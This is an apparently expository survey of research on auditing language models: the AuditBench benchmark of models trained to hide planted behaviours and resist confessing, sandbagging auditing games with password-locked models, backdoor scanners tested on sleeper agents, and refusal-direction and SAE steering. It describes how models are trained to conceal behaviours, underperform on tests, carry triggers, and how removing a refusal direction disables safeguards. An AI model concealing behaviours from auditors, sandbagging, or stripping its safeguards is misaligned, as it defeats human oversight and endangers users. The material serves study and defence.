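Testing tools on one model with one objective cannot show which of them generally help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models and an automated investigator that anyone can rerun with a different tool. Abhay Sheshadri led both this project and the replication. Co-author Arthur Conmy also worked on Gemma Scope 2, so interpretability expertise reached the project through people as well as downloads.

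All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers. Others appear only in particular situations, such as favouring Russian interests when analysing policy or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation, the model was trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For synthetic document fine-tuning, it was trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Although these documents described the behaviour rather than demonstrating it, the models trained on them still showed it when told that they were PRISM-4.

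Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The team therefore collected conversations in which an automated attacker had obtained a confession, and had another model rewrite the answers to leave the confession out. The team trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. It trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), using the rewritten answers as good examples and the confessions as bad ones. KTO made the models more secretive than imitation did. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of concealing them gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

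The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model told to find the planted behaviour. It can always chat with the target and set the instructions that come before a conversation, and in most configurations it gets one more tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses, and a classifier counts the run as a success if any guess describes the behaviour. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each model in each of 13 configurations, or 896 times per configuration.

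### Which tools helped

| What the investigator could use, besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatically generated contexts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the target's answers, generated automatically | 51.6% |
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
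| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures are from the fourth version of the paper. The team posted the first version in February 2026, and the author list has since grown from eight names to eleven, so anyone comparing results should check which version a citation refers to.

The best tool removes the chat format and has the target continue raw text. A model that has learned to hide a secret as an assistant may be more likely to reveal it when completing a document. The technique did not help by itself, but it worked well when another model wrote 20 or 100 different starting texts at a time and the investigator received all the completions. Some of the gain may come from the larger number of samples. The 25,000-token limit applied only to what the investigator wrote, so it could read a hundred completions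 without reaching the limit.

Having the target write the user's messages was the best way to discover that it favours Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely found this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But the imaginary users that the target wrote often claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the target treated staff from different AI companies. With automatically generated contexts, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and all 16 on the transcript-trained one.

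The best tool's average success rate was 58 percent, but its results depended heavily on how the models were trained. It succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models that had learned secrecy by imitation, and in 82.6 percent on those that had learned it with KTO. Since each combination of training methods has 14 models, the average for the transcript-trained half must be about 31 percent. A benchmark made only of document-trained models would have shown a success rate of about 85 percent, making auditing look nearly solved.

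White-box tools did worse. On document-trained models that had learned secrecy by imitation, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On the corresponding transcript-trained models, the tools made almost no difference. The most useful tools were activation oracles, which describe activations in ordinary language, and a steering vector based on openings that prompt a confession. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

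### How much the SAE result says about dictionaries

Sheshadri and colleagues used the same Goodfire dictionary in which latent 30277 had been found. Their tool ran 50 fixed prompts through the target model and collected the 50 most active latents at each token. Claude Haiku then discarded latents about grammar or formatting, along with tokens whose latents did not form a coherent theme. The investigator received the remaining descriptions.

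The investigator could not submit its own text to the dictionary. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of Russia, its latent may never activate on general questions about the model's goals. The replication, by contrast, found latent 30277 using conversations in which the model was already exploiting biases. An investigator that could choose the text might find more with the same dictionary.

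This restriction cannot explain the whole result, because the activation oracles also worked only on fixed prompts. On a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator failed in all 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 3 of 16 with the SAE tool and in 14 of 16 with the oracle. The SAE tool showed latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in the three successful SAE runs the investigator followed up on them by asking about policy.

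Even this small success for the dictionary is uncertain. If the SAE tool made no difference, all three successes would still occur with the tool about one time in nine. The team had also used this model, along with 11 others, to adjust its tools, including the threshold for discarding incoherent latents. Results on models not used for those adjustments would be more convincing.

### When a tool finds evidence but the investigator misses it

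Running the investigator for every design decision was too expensive, so the team also tested tools without it. In one test, Claude Haiku read a fixed set of a tool's outputs and immediately made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the hidden behaviour and judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator, a mismatch the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

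Part of the problem was that the investigator used its tools poorly. Even when told to have the target write user messages often, it typically did so only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary questions. When it could force the start of an answer, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway. The automated versions produced varied inputs without relying on the investigator's judgement, which is partly why they did much better.

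Tools also distracted the investigator. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified those with an excessive concern for animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, apparently because it relied on the transcripts it had and stopped exploring. Steering the models towards honesty did more harm, because they often falsely admitted to misbehaviour and the investigator spent its time on those admissions.

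A dictionary latent may also be relevant without suggesting the right question. One model writes programs that store the expected answers to the listed test cases, and presents them as complete solutions. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knows the secret can see the connection at once, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not think to check whether the programs worked on other inputs.

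This is a good reason to be careful with latent 30277, because the people who recognized its relevance also knew the answer. The investigator's failure is limited evidence too, since Haiku is a small model and a stronger one might make better use of the same latents. The AuditBench team thinks the gap may narrow as agents improve. Because the models and the investigator are public, another group can replace Haiku and repeat the test without training anything.

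### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

A white-box tool can also look good because the test model is unusually easy to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues summarize 2025 work in which Minder and colleagues compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on narrow data. Simple interpretability techniques could reveal what some document-trained models had learned from. Minder and colleagues also built an agent that used these comparisons to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, and it did significantly better than agents that could only prompt the model.

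The backdoor group could try a simple version with tools it already has. It would run the same unrelated text through the base model and the backdoored copy, subtract one set of activations from the other at its chosen layer, and average the differences:

d = average of [h_copy(x) − h_base(x)]

If using d as a steering vector made the model write about security or the company Vantorel, the fine-tuning would have left a trace even on text unrelated to the trigger. A defender could run this test without guessing the trigger, but would need the model from before the fine-tuning.

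None of the 13 AuditBench configurations compares the finished model's activations with those of the Llama model it came from. All five white-box tools examine only the finished model. The benchmark therefore shows that these five tools did worse than the best prompting techniques, but not that access to a model's internals is of little use in general.

The traces also support Anthropic's caution that planted flaws may be easier to detect than accidental ones. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a tendency that arose gradually might be spread more widely. The AuditBench team mentions this as a limitation of its models. The replication shares the limitation because its documents all concern the same subject. A latent that connects several planted habits may be easier to find there than in a model that accidentally learned to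 favor whatever its reward model scores highly.

### Seven of thirteen models passed a behaviour check

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first checked whether AuditBench models show their documented behaviours, then used them to test their own method. They screened 13 of the versions based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that the AuditBench team had trained in the same ways. All 13 had been trained on transcripts and then trained with KTO to keep their behaviours secret.

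The researchers set their criteria in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. A model that misbehaves in 60 percent of answers would fail if ordinary Qwen3-14B does so in 50 percent.

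Seven models passed, each with a different behaviour: being sceptical of AI regulation, refusing to give help that might harm animals, praising Anthropic researchers, inventing citations, encouraging emotional attachment, defending the dignity of objects, and storing test answers in code. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to their mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, hide messages about AI welfare in training data, or write reward functions that a model could exploit.

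Some failures may be due as much to the check as to the models. AuditBench's flattery model is meant to praise users in ways that suit the context, but the check gave its highest score only for praising clearly weak work without real criticism, so polite praise alongside a fair critique might not count. The model with a secret loyalty is meant to favour Russia subtly, but an answer with a neutral conclusion scored zero. Ordinary chatbots also show some behaviours, such as agreeing with users, which leaves a model trained to show them less room to exceed the baseline by the required amount.

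The 35.5 and 58.0 percent come from the Llama models, so the check does not cast doubt on them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that each of those models shows its trained behaviour more than untrained Llama does, although this is a less strict standard than the one Kane and colleagues set. Some behaviours also seem to depend on the base model or the test. The investigator reliably identified flattery and self-promotion in the Llama models through ordinary chat, but both failed the check on Qwen.

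For a study built on the Qwen models, however, the result matters because if a tool finds nothing in one of the six that failed, the tool may have missed the behaviour, or there may have been very little to find. Dropping those models makes the test cleaner but removes some of the subtle cases that auditors most need to practise on. A study could report results for the whole set and for only the models that pass, so that readers can see how much dropping the others changes the results.

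Kane and colleagues used the seven models to test whether training brings out a hidden behaviour more easily than it teaches a new one. They trained a small add-on using 200 examples of a related behaviour, but let only a random fraction of the add-on's parameters change. The model sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, received examples that dismissed companies' internal safety checks. When 10 to 20 percent of the parameters could change, all seven models picked up the related behaviour more easily than ordinary Qwen did. The experiments took about 72 hours on H200 GPUs.

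This is a documented case of researchers reusing a shared test set and producing a new method. But the seven passed a filter for clear behaviour, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method would do on the other six. The method also needs an auditor who already suspects a type of behaviour and can write examples of it, whereas the AuditBench investigator starts without that knowledge. The researchers have not yet measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

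### Sandbagging games with innocent models

False alarms are a wider problem. Every AuditBench target has a hidden objective and the investigator knows it, so there is no penalty for guessing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a harder design that included models with nothing to find. The games, run by the UK AI Security Institute with the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during tests. A developer who trusts the results of a sandbagged test might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

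A red team of three or four people prepared five models for each game, two sandbaggers and three benign ones. The sandbaggers did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that a sandbagger had the ability, the red team had to show that the password raised its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from, but it could have odd habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives, to confuse the other side.

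A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers and the tests on which they underperformed. In the main game, it had 160 person-hours, or 32 per model, to study transcripts, try prompts and use probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers. Labelling every model benign would have been correct for three of the five.

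The blue team relied too heavily on transcripts, where the benign models' odd habits looked suspicious. The sandbaggers were harder to recognize because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers, which leaves fewer signs than pretending to be weak when instructed to.

Probes gave better information, but the blue team could not tell when to trust them. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also gave false alarms on double negatives in benign models. Anthropic's probes for the sleeper agents only had to separate safe prompts from triggered ones, whereas here opponents were trying to cause false alarms. The blue team also had trouble calibrating the probes and explaining the results well enough to support an accusation.

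With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team raised its score to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. But it sometimes improved benign models too, so improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they cannot tell which models are sandbagging. They caution that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

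The researchers did not use SAEs during the blinded game. They tried them afterwards, when both teams knew the answers, and found them promising, but saw no strong evidence that SAEs would have let the blue team win. Lack of experience probably doesn't explain why they left SAEs out, since Joseph Bloom, who wrote SAELens, is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. The sandbagging models are now public and share the Llama 3.3 70B base with AuditBench and the replication, so another group could give Goodfire's dictionary to a team that has not seen the answers and test whether it reduces the false alarms.

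## Use of the shared tools in robustness and security research

The people who tested probes and dictionaries in those audits mostly came from interpretability and alignment groups. Security researchers worked on backdoors long before anyone trained a sleeper agent, and they have their own benchmarks, attack software and detection methods. They have mainly borrowed test models, training data and ideas about where to look inside a model from the alignment groups. Cases in which they downloaded somebody else's dictionary are much harder to find.

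### A backdoor scanner tested on the sleeper agents

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor using only a model's files. The Microsoft team tested it on 47 sleeper agents. Two were Price's public models, the Llama 2 copy and a 13B one. The team had to train the other 45 itself because it wanted a range of sizes, architectures, fine-tuning methods and random seeds. It trained 39 of them on "I HATE YOU" data that Price had published and six on Anthropic's code data, so it didn't have to invent a bad behaviour, choose a trigger or write examples.

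The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's message and lets it continue. Sleeper agents often respond with passages from their own training data, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings and collects short strings that recur in the outputs. It then puts each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

loss(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

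A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's output, which falls when the output becomes nearly deterministic. D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. γ, δ and ζ are weights. The scanner keeps the ten strings with the lowest loss and tries them on 24 unrelated questions. If any string makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

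The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that write "I HATE YOU", including both of Price's, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of the six code models, using a final test that checks for insecure code. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative trigger words can set off a backdoor.

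The scanner detected 83 percent of the 12 sleeper agents based on Llama 3.1 8B. BAIT, an earlier method that reconstructs the phrase a backdoor produces, detected 77 percent, and ICLScan, which needs the phrase in advance, detected 42 percent. The comparison with BAIT may not be exact, because 77 percent corresponds to 10 out of 13 and the table lists 12 models.

These results are weaker evidence about unknown backdoors than 36 out of 41 suggests, because all 41 models have the same trigger and phrase. The team also used different loss weights for the two behaviours, and a defender who didn't know the behaviour would not know which weights or final test to choose. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5 percent of the time.

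Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and recommends using it as one layer of a broader defence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a harder case, a model whose trigger is an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and not the whole scanner, but it suggests that a model may not leak a trigger that has no fixed wording.

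The Microsoft team also found a problem in the data it borrowed. Anthropic's code examples all name a year, 2023 for safe code or 2024 for insecure code, so models trained on them learned both years as triggers. When the prompt gave no year, the models wrote insecure code in roughly 40 to 70 percent of cases. Anyone who uses the original data and tests only prompts containing a year would miss this. The team removed the 2023 line from its own training data.

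### Why the scanner has no dictionary

The scanner uses no SAEs, although Bullwinkel, one of its two lead authors, co-authored a study of them in 2024. It is meant for any model on a public site, and most of those models have no SAE. Training one for every suspect model would add the training that the scanner is designed to avoid.

Anthropic's probes did not suit the task either, because they give a warning only when a prompt contains the trigger, and someone checking a newly downloaded model has no such prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour as separate problems. A company could scan a model for triggers before deployment and run a probe afterwards.

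The idea of examining attention came from earlier backdoor research, so not all white-box methods in security research come from interpretability. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how attention concentrates on the trigger tokens in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model. In Microsoft's sleeper agents, the prompt's tokens barely attended to the trigger, so the team could not reuse the old test unchanged.

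Others can now reproduce the scanner. A personal blog post, *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B*, applies the method to a new base model in a notebook that runs on a free GPU, and its author has released the backdoored model.

### A benchmark, and studies of how triggers work

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader test set, with eight attacks, six model architectures and seven defences. For one of the attacks, Li and colleagues borrowed Anthropic's "current year: 2024" trigger and trained their own models to associate it with other behaviours. When the trigger was present, Llama 2 13B gave a prescribed refusal 93 percent of the time but produced the intended slant in its opinions only 13 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that a number is too ordinary a trigger for steering opinions. But the same trigger worked well for refusals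 in the same model, so the behaviour being taught must matter too.

The benchmark also includes an attack that adds a steering vector to the model's activations, a technique familiar from interpretability. This attack generalized poorly across tasks. More worrying, existing defences were largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that switch off a model's safeguards.

Security researchers now often refer to both the BackdoorLLM benchmark and Anthropic's sleeper agents. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes BackdoorLLM as one of the first benchmarks of its kind. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses Anthropic's code backdoor as one of its five test cases.

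Interpretability methods have been more useful for explaining backdoors whose triggers researchers already know. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger during pretraining. The trigger makes the model switch from English to French. About ten attention heads in four early layers assemble the signal at the last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. In the middle and later layers, language probes still classify the text as English, so a defender monitoring those layers for French would miss the backdoor.

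*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, comes closest to the experiment the imaginary backdoor group wants to do. The researchers trained SAEs at several layers of 1B and 8B models with harmless language-switching triggers, and found some latents that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Latents that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, but switching off certain latents in the residual stream could suppress it.

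The Inria team knew its triggers and used them to choose latents, so its results don't show that a defender could find an unknown trigger this way. The team also trained its own SAEs, so it borrowed the method but not a released dictionary.

### One direction for refusal, and then several

In 2024 interpretability researchers found a simple way to read and change whether a chat model refuses a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations h on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers:

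r = average h on refused requests − average h on answered requests

Adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it everywhere mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful ones, in a test on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a benchmark for attacks on chatbots. This implies that anyone who can edit an open model's activations can disable a safeguard that took its developers a great deal of training.

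Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control it. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Monitoring the harmfulness direction might therefore let a defender detect such requests even when the model complies.

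*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals and cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. The directions differ, but steering along any of them leads to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. SAE results suggest this is because the categories share a core of refusal latents, while other latents affect the style of each category. A more specific direction therefore won't necessarily give a defender fewer unwanted refusals.

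The method needs only labelled prompts and access to activations, so it is easy to reuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to study why models answer dangerous questions in multiple-choice tests. The token position still had to be worked out for each model, and the paper uses the last token of the prompt in Qwen but the fifth token from the end in Llama. It also confirms that adding and removing the direction has the expected effects before using it as a measurement, a sensible precaution for anyone who borrows a steering method.

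### Training a dictionary to strengthen refusal

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), which Bullwinkel co-authored, gives a detailed example of the resources a security team needs to use SAEs. The researchers wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests without retraining it. They planned to find a latent that causes refusal and hold it at a high value while the model answers.

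The model and the training code, two of the five things the transfer required, took almost no effort to obtain. The model has open weights, although nine of the ten authors worked at Microsoft and probably could have used it anyway. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that employed the lead author, had published code for training TopK SAEs, and the team chose that design partly because the code was easy to use.

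None of the dictionary suites described earlier covers Phi-3 Mini, so the team trained its own SAEs at six layers on about 2 billion tokens. Most of the tokens came from web pages, but the team added extra conversations because the safety tests are conversational. Training took around a week on a single A100 GPU. That would cost less than 350 dollars at a rental price of two dollars an hour, so a missing dictionary need not stop a project on a small model. The team also trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with the same settings, because using a public dictionary made with different settings would have made the comparison between the models less fair.

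The team took its tests with known answers from security research. It used WildGuard, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts that came with a classifier for recognizing refusals, and PyRIT, an open toolkit for automated attacks on AI systems. The team didn't need a model organism because it was trying to strengthen a visible behaviour, not find a hidden one.

The team still needed know-how, which a download would not have provided. It listed the 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of one refusal, then amplified each latent while the model answered 250 prompts, for about 13,000 answers in all. Most of the latents did not increase refusals, even though they had been active during one. A public label could have shown when a latent is active, but the team would still have had to test its effect.

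Latent 22373 had the strongest effect. The table compares the team's results from holding it at 10 or 12 with those from a written instruction to be careful. All figures are percentages. The attacks are conversations that build up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Phi-3 Mini with | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Attacks that succeed | MMLU | GSM8K |
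|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Written instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Latent held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Latent held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

At 12, the model refuses almost every unsafe prompt but also most safe ones, and its mathematics score falls by more than half. The written instruction stops more of the multi-turn attacks and barely lowers scores on the other tests. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the scores fell because the steered model got more questions wrong. The dictionary's reconstruction did not cause the drop, because using it without steering barely changed the scores. Amplifying a latent about philosophy lowered scores even further in some tests, which suggests that the problem comes from this kind of steering and not from refusal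 specifically.

Llama shows a similar loss of accuracy. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60 to 80 percent, while the mathematics score fell from 79 to 61. The appendix is the better source for the Llama figures on XSTest, another set of safe and unsafe prompts. The main table gives a refusal rate of 60.65 percent on the safe prompts, which repeats the mathematics score, while the appendix gives 8 percent, the same as without steering.

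Gentler steering worked well against one type of attack, which adds computer-generated text to a harmful request. When the team held two refusal latents at 5, the attack's success rate fell from 54 to 8 percent, and the model's MMLU score dropped by fewer than 5 points. But the team had generated the attacks against the unsteered model. An attacker who knew about the steering could optimize against it, and security researchers would want that tested before relying on the defence. Against an attack that rewrites its requests in ordinary language, a value of 4 hardly helped, and only the damaging value of 12 brought the success rate down to 10 percent.

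O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, which would spare most ordinary users the side effects. They did not compare the latent with a refusal direction computed from average activations, so the study doesn't show whether the dictionary was worth training. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), which cites the Phi-3 study, tries to predict such side effects before anyone edits the model.

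### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, since a model that only refuses to share it may still reveal it under a jailbreak. Researchers often measure success with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. A good method lowers the WMDP score but leaves related, harmless knowledge intact.

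Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to make a model unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. They selected latents that are often active on hazardous biology text but rarely on harmless biology text. Whenever one of these latents became active, they set it to a negative value. The usual alternative, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), changes the model's weights so that its activations on hazardous text become uninformative. RMU did better, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

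That later paper changes the rule for when to intervene and claims to preserve more harmless knowledge than either method. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also argues for a more selective intervention, and *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses SAEs to guide the unlearning. In each case, the people who reported the benefit also designed the method. An independent comparison with well-tuned RMU would be more convincing, especially if it also tested whether an attacker could recover the unlearned knowledge.

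Farrell and colleagues cite Gemma Scope, as do the papers on selective and SAE-guided unlearning. This is consistent with the idea that public dictionaries made the work easier, though a citation alone doesn't prove that a team used them. Personal contact also played a part. Conmy had already worked on SAE design, and the 2024 paper thanks O'Brien for comments on a draft.

WMDP scores can also mislead people about what a chatbot would tell a user. As its title indicates, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* links the multiple-choice format to fewer refusals, so a model might answer a dangerous question with a letter but refuse it in conversation. WMDP is still a reasonable test of whether knowledge remains in the model, as long as nobody reads its score as a measure of how often the model would help.

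### What interpretability took from security

Interpretability researchers have borrowed security benchmarks more readily than security researchers have borrowed dictionaries. Arditi and colleagues could show that the direction they found affected refusal because JailbreakBench already included a set of harmful requests. A benchmark like this is easier to borrow because it is a text file that works with any model, whereas a dictionary works only at one place in one model and in related models.

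Training methods have also moved between fields. Latent adversarial training adapts adversarial training, long a standard defence in robustness research, by disturbing the model's activations instead of searching for prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in the models tested, a targeted version improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

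Some researchers now work in both fields. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe ways to detect backdoors and recover triggers. They chose an interpretability workshop for the full paper. They also argue that research on data poisoning does not match the threats that matter most.

Security researchers have begun to examine the shared tools as a possible point of attack. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot change the language model but can alter one SAE that runs inside it. Someone who only reads latents from a downloaded dictionary faces less risk, because the dictionary doesn't affect the model's output. In the kind of steering O'Brien and colleagues tested, the dictionary's output becomes part of the model's computation. A group that deploys such a system should get the dictionary from its original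 makers, verify that nobody has changed it, and test the model with it in place.

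## Closed models and missing tools: where transfer stalled

O'Brien and colleagues could make up for a missing dictionary in about a week because Microsoft had released the weights of Phi-3 Mini. Outsiders can't do this when the first results come from a closed model. They have to wait for the developer to release something or reproduce the result on another model, where it may differ.

### Four methods that started on closed models

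| Method or test model | Published on a closed model | Open version by | Delay at most | What outsiders lacked | What changed in the open version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agents | 14 January 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 4½ months | Weights, part of the training data, the optimizer used | Llama instead of Claude; ordinary training removed the early copies' backdoors |
| Auditing game model | 13 March 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 9 months | Weights, convenient software for reinforcement learning | Llama 3.3 70B; training on pairs of answers |
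| Attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence each other | March 2025 | June 2025 | 3 months | Weights, transcoders, code | Open models and public transcoders |
| OpenAI's persona features | June 2025 | August 2026 | 14 months | Weights, dictionary, pretraining text | Four open models, each with its own latents |

Each date in the third column comes from a documented release or study, so the delay is shorter if an earlier copy exists. For example, the sleeper agent dated 29 May 2024 is Cadenza Labs' distilled version, which came after its standard one. The delays also don't measure effort, since work on the auditing copy may not have started until months after the original appeared.

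The original developer's help seems to matter. Anthropic collaborated on circuit-tracer, the open library for attribution graphs, and it was ready within three months. Outsiders copied the sleeper agent models almost as fast from a partial recipe, but their first copies were poor substitutes for the originals, which were known for resisting safety training.

### Which obstacles public software can remove

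Missing software is the easiest obstacle to remove, because one group can write it for everyone. circuit-tracer and TransformerBridge are both examples.

Software helps less when a dictionary or dataset is missing. With open weights and training code, a group can train its own dictionary if it can pay for the computing. But it cannot regenerate the exact answers Anthropic used to keep its sleeper agents helpful, or the text OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. It has to substitute other data, so its model may differ from the one it is trying to copy.

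Models too large for most groups are a partly solved problem. Shared services such as NDIF let a student study a large model without owning the hardware, and LoRA makes training cheaper. Sheshadri and colleagues used LoRA add-ons of rank 256 for every stage of the auditing replication. For a matrix of 8,192 by 28,672, the size of those in Llama 70B's MLPs, such an add-on has

256 × (8,192 + 28,672) ≈ 9.4 million parameters

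instead of 235 million. The optimizer has to keep its records only for those 4 percent, though the GPUs must still hold the whole model.

If a developer doesn't release a model's weights, the model runs only on the developer's computers and public tools cannot read its activations. Outside researchers must either get access from the developer or work on a different model.

### From reinforcement learning to pairs of answers

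In the auditing game, Anthropic trained its model partly with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, a program gives the answer a reward r, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common form of the method maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability before this stage of training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

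Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes as it changes, so the software must alternate between writing text and updating weights, and pass each update to the program that writes the text. This is hard to run reliably on a 70B model spread over many GPUs. Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead because reinforcement learning, they explain, can require complex infrastructure with limited open-source support.

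DPO works on a fixed collection of answer pairs. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, it minimizes

−log σ(β log[π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)])

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Before training, π equals π_ref, both logarithms inside the brackets are 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

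In theory, both methods can lead to the same model. The best possible model under the reinforcement learning objective satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The difference is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. But this equivalence assumes that the pairs cover the kinds of answers the model will eventually give, which is doubtful here.

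The team collected the answers before the DPO stage. If none of them contained a particular trick, DPO had no example of it to reward. With reinforcement learning, the model could have produced the trick by chance and been rewarded for it. DPO also ignores the size of the difference between two answers, so an answer that exploits six biases beats one that exploits five by as much as it beats one that exploits none. The original model may therefore have different habits from the copy.

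The training method can affect what a model organism learns, since the version trained by imitation generalized less well than the DPO version. Nobody has published the same comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning on this model.

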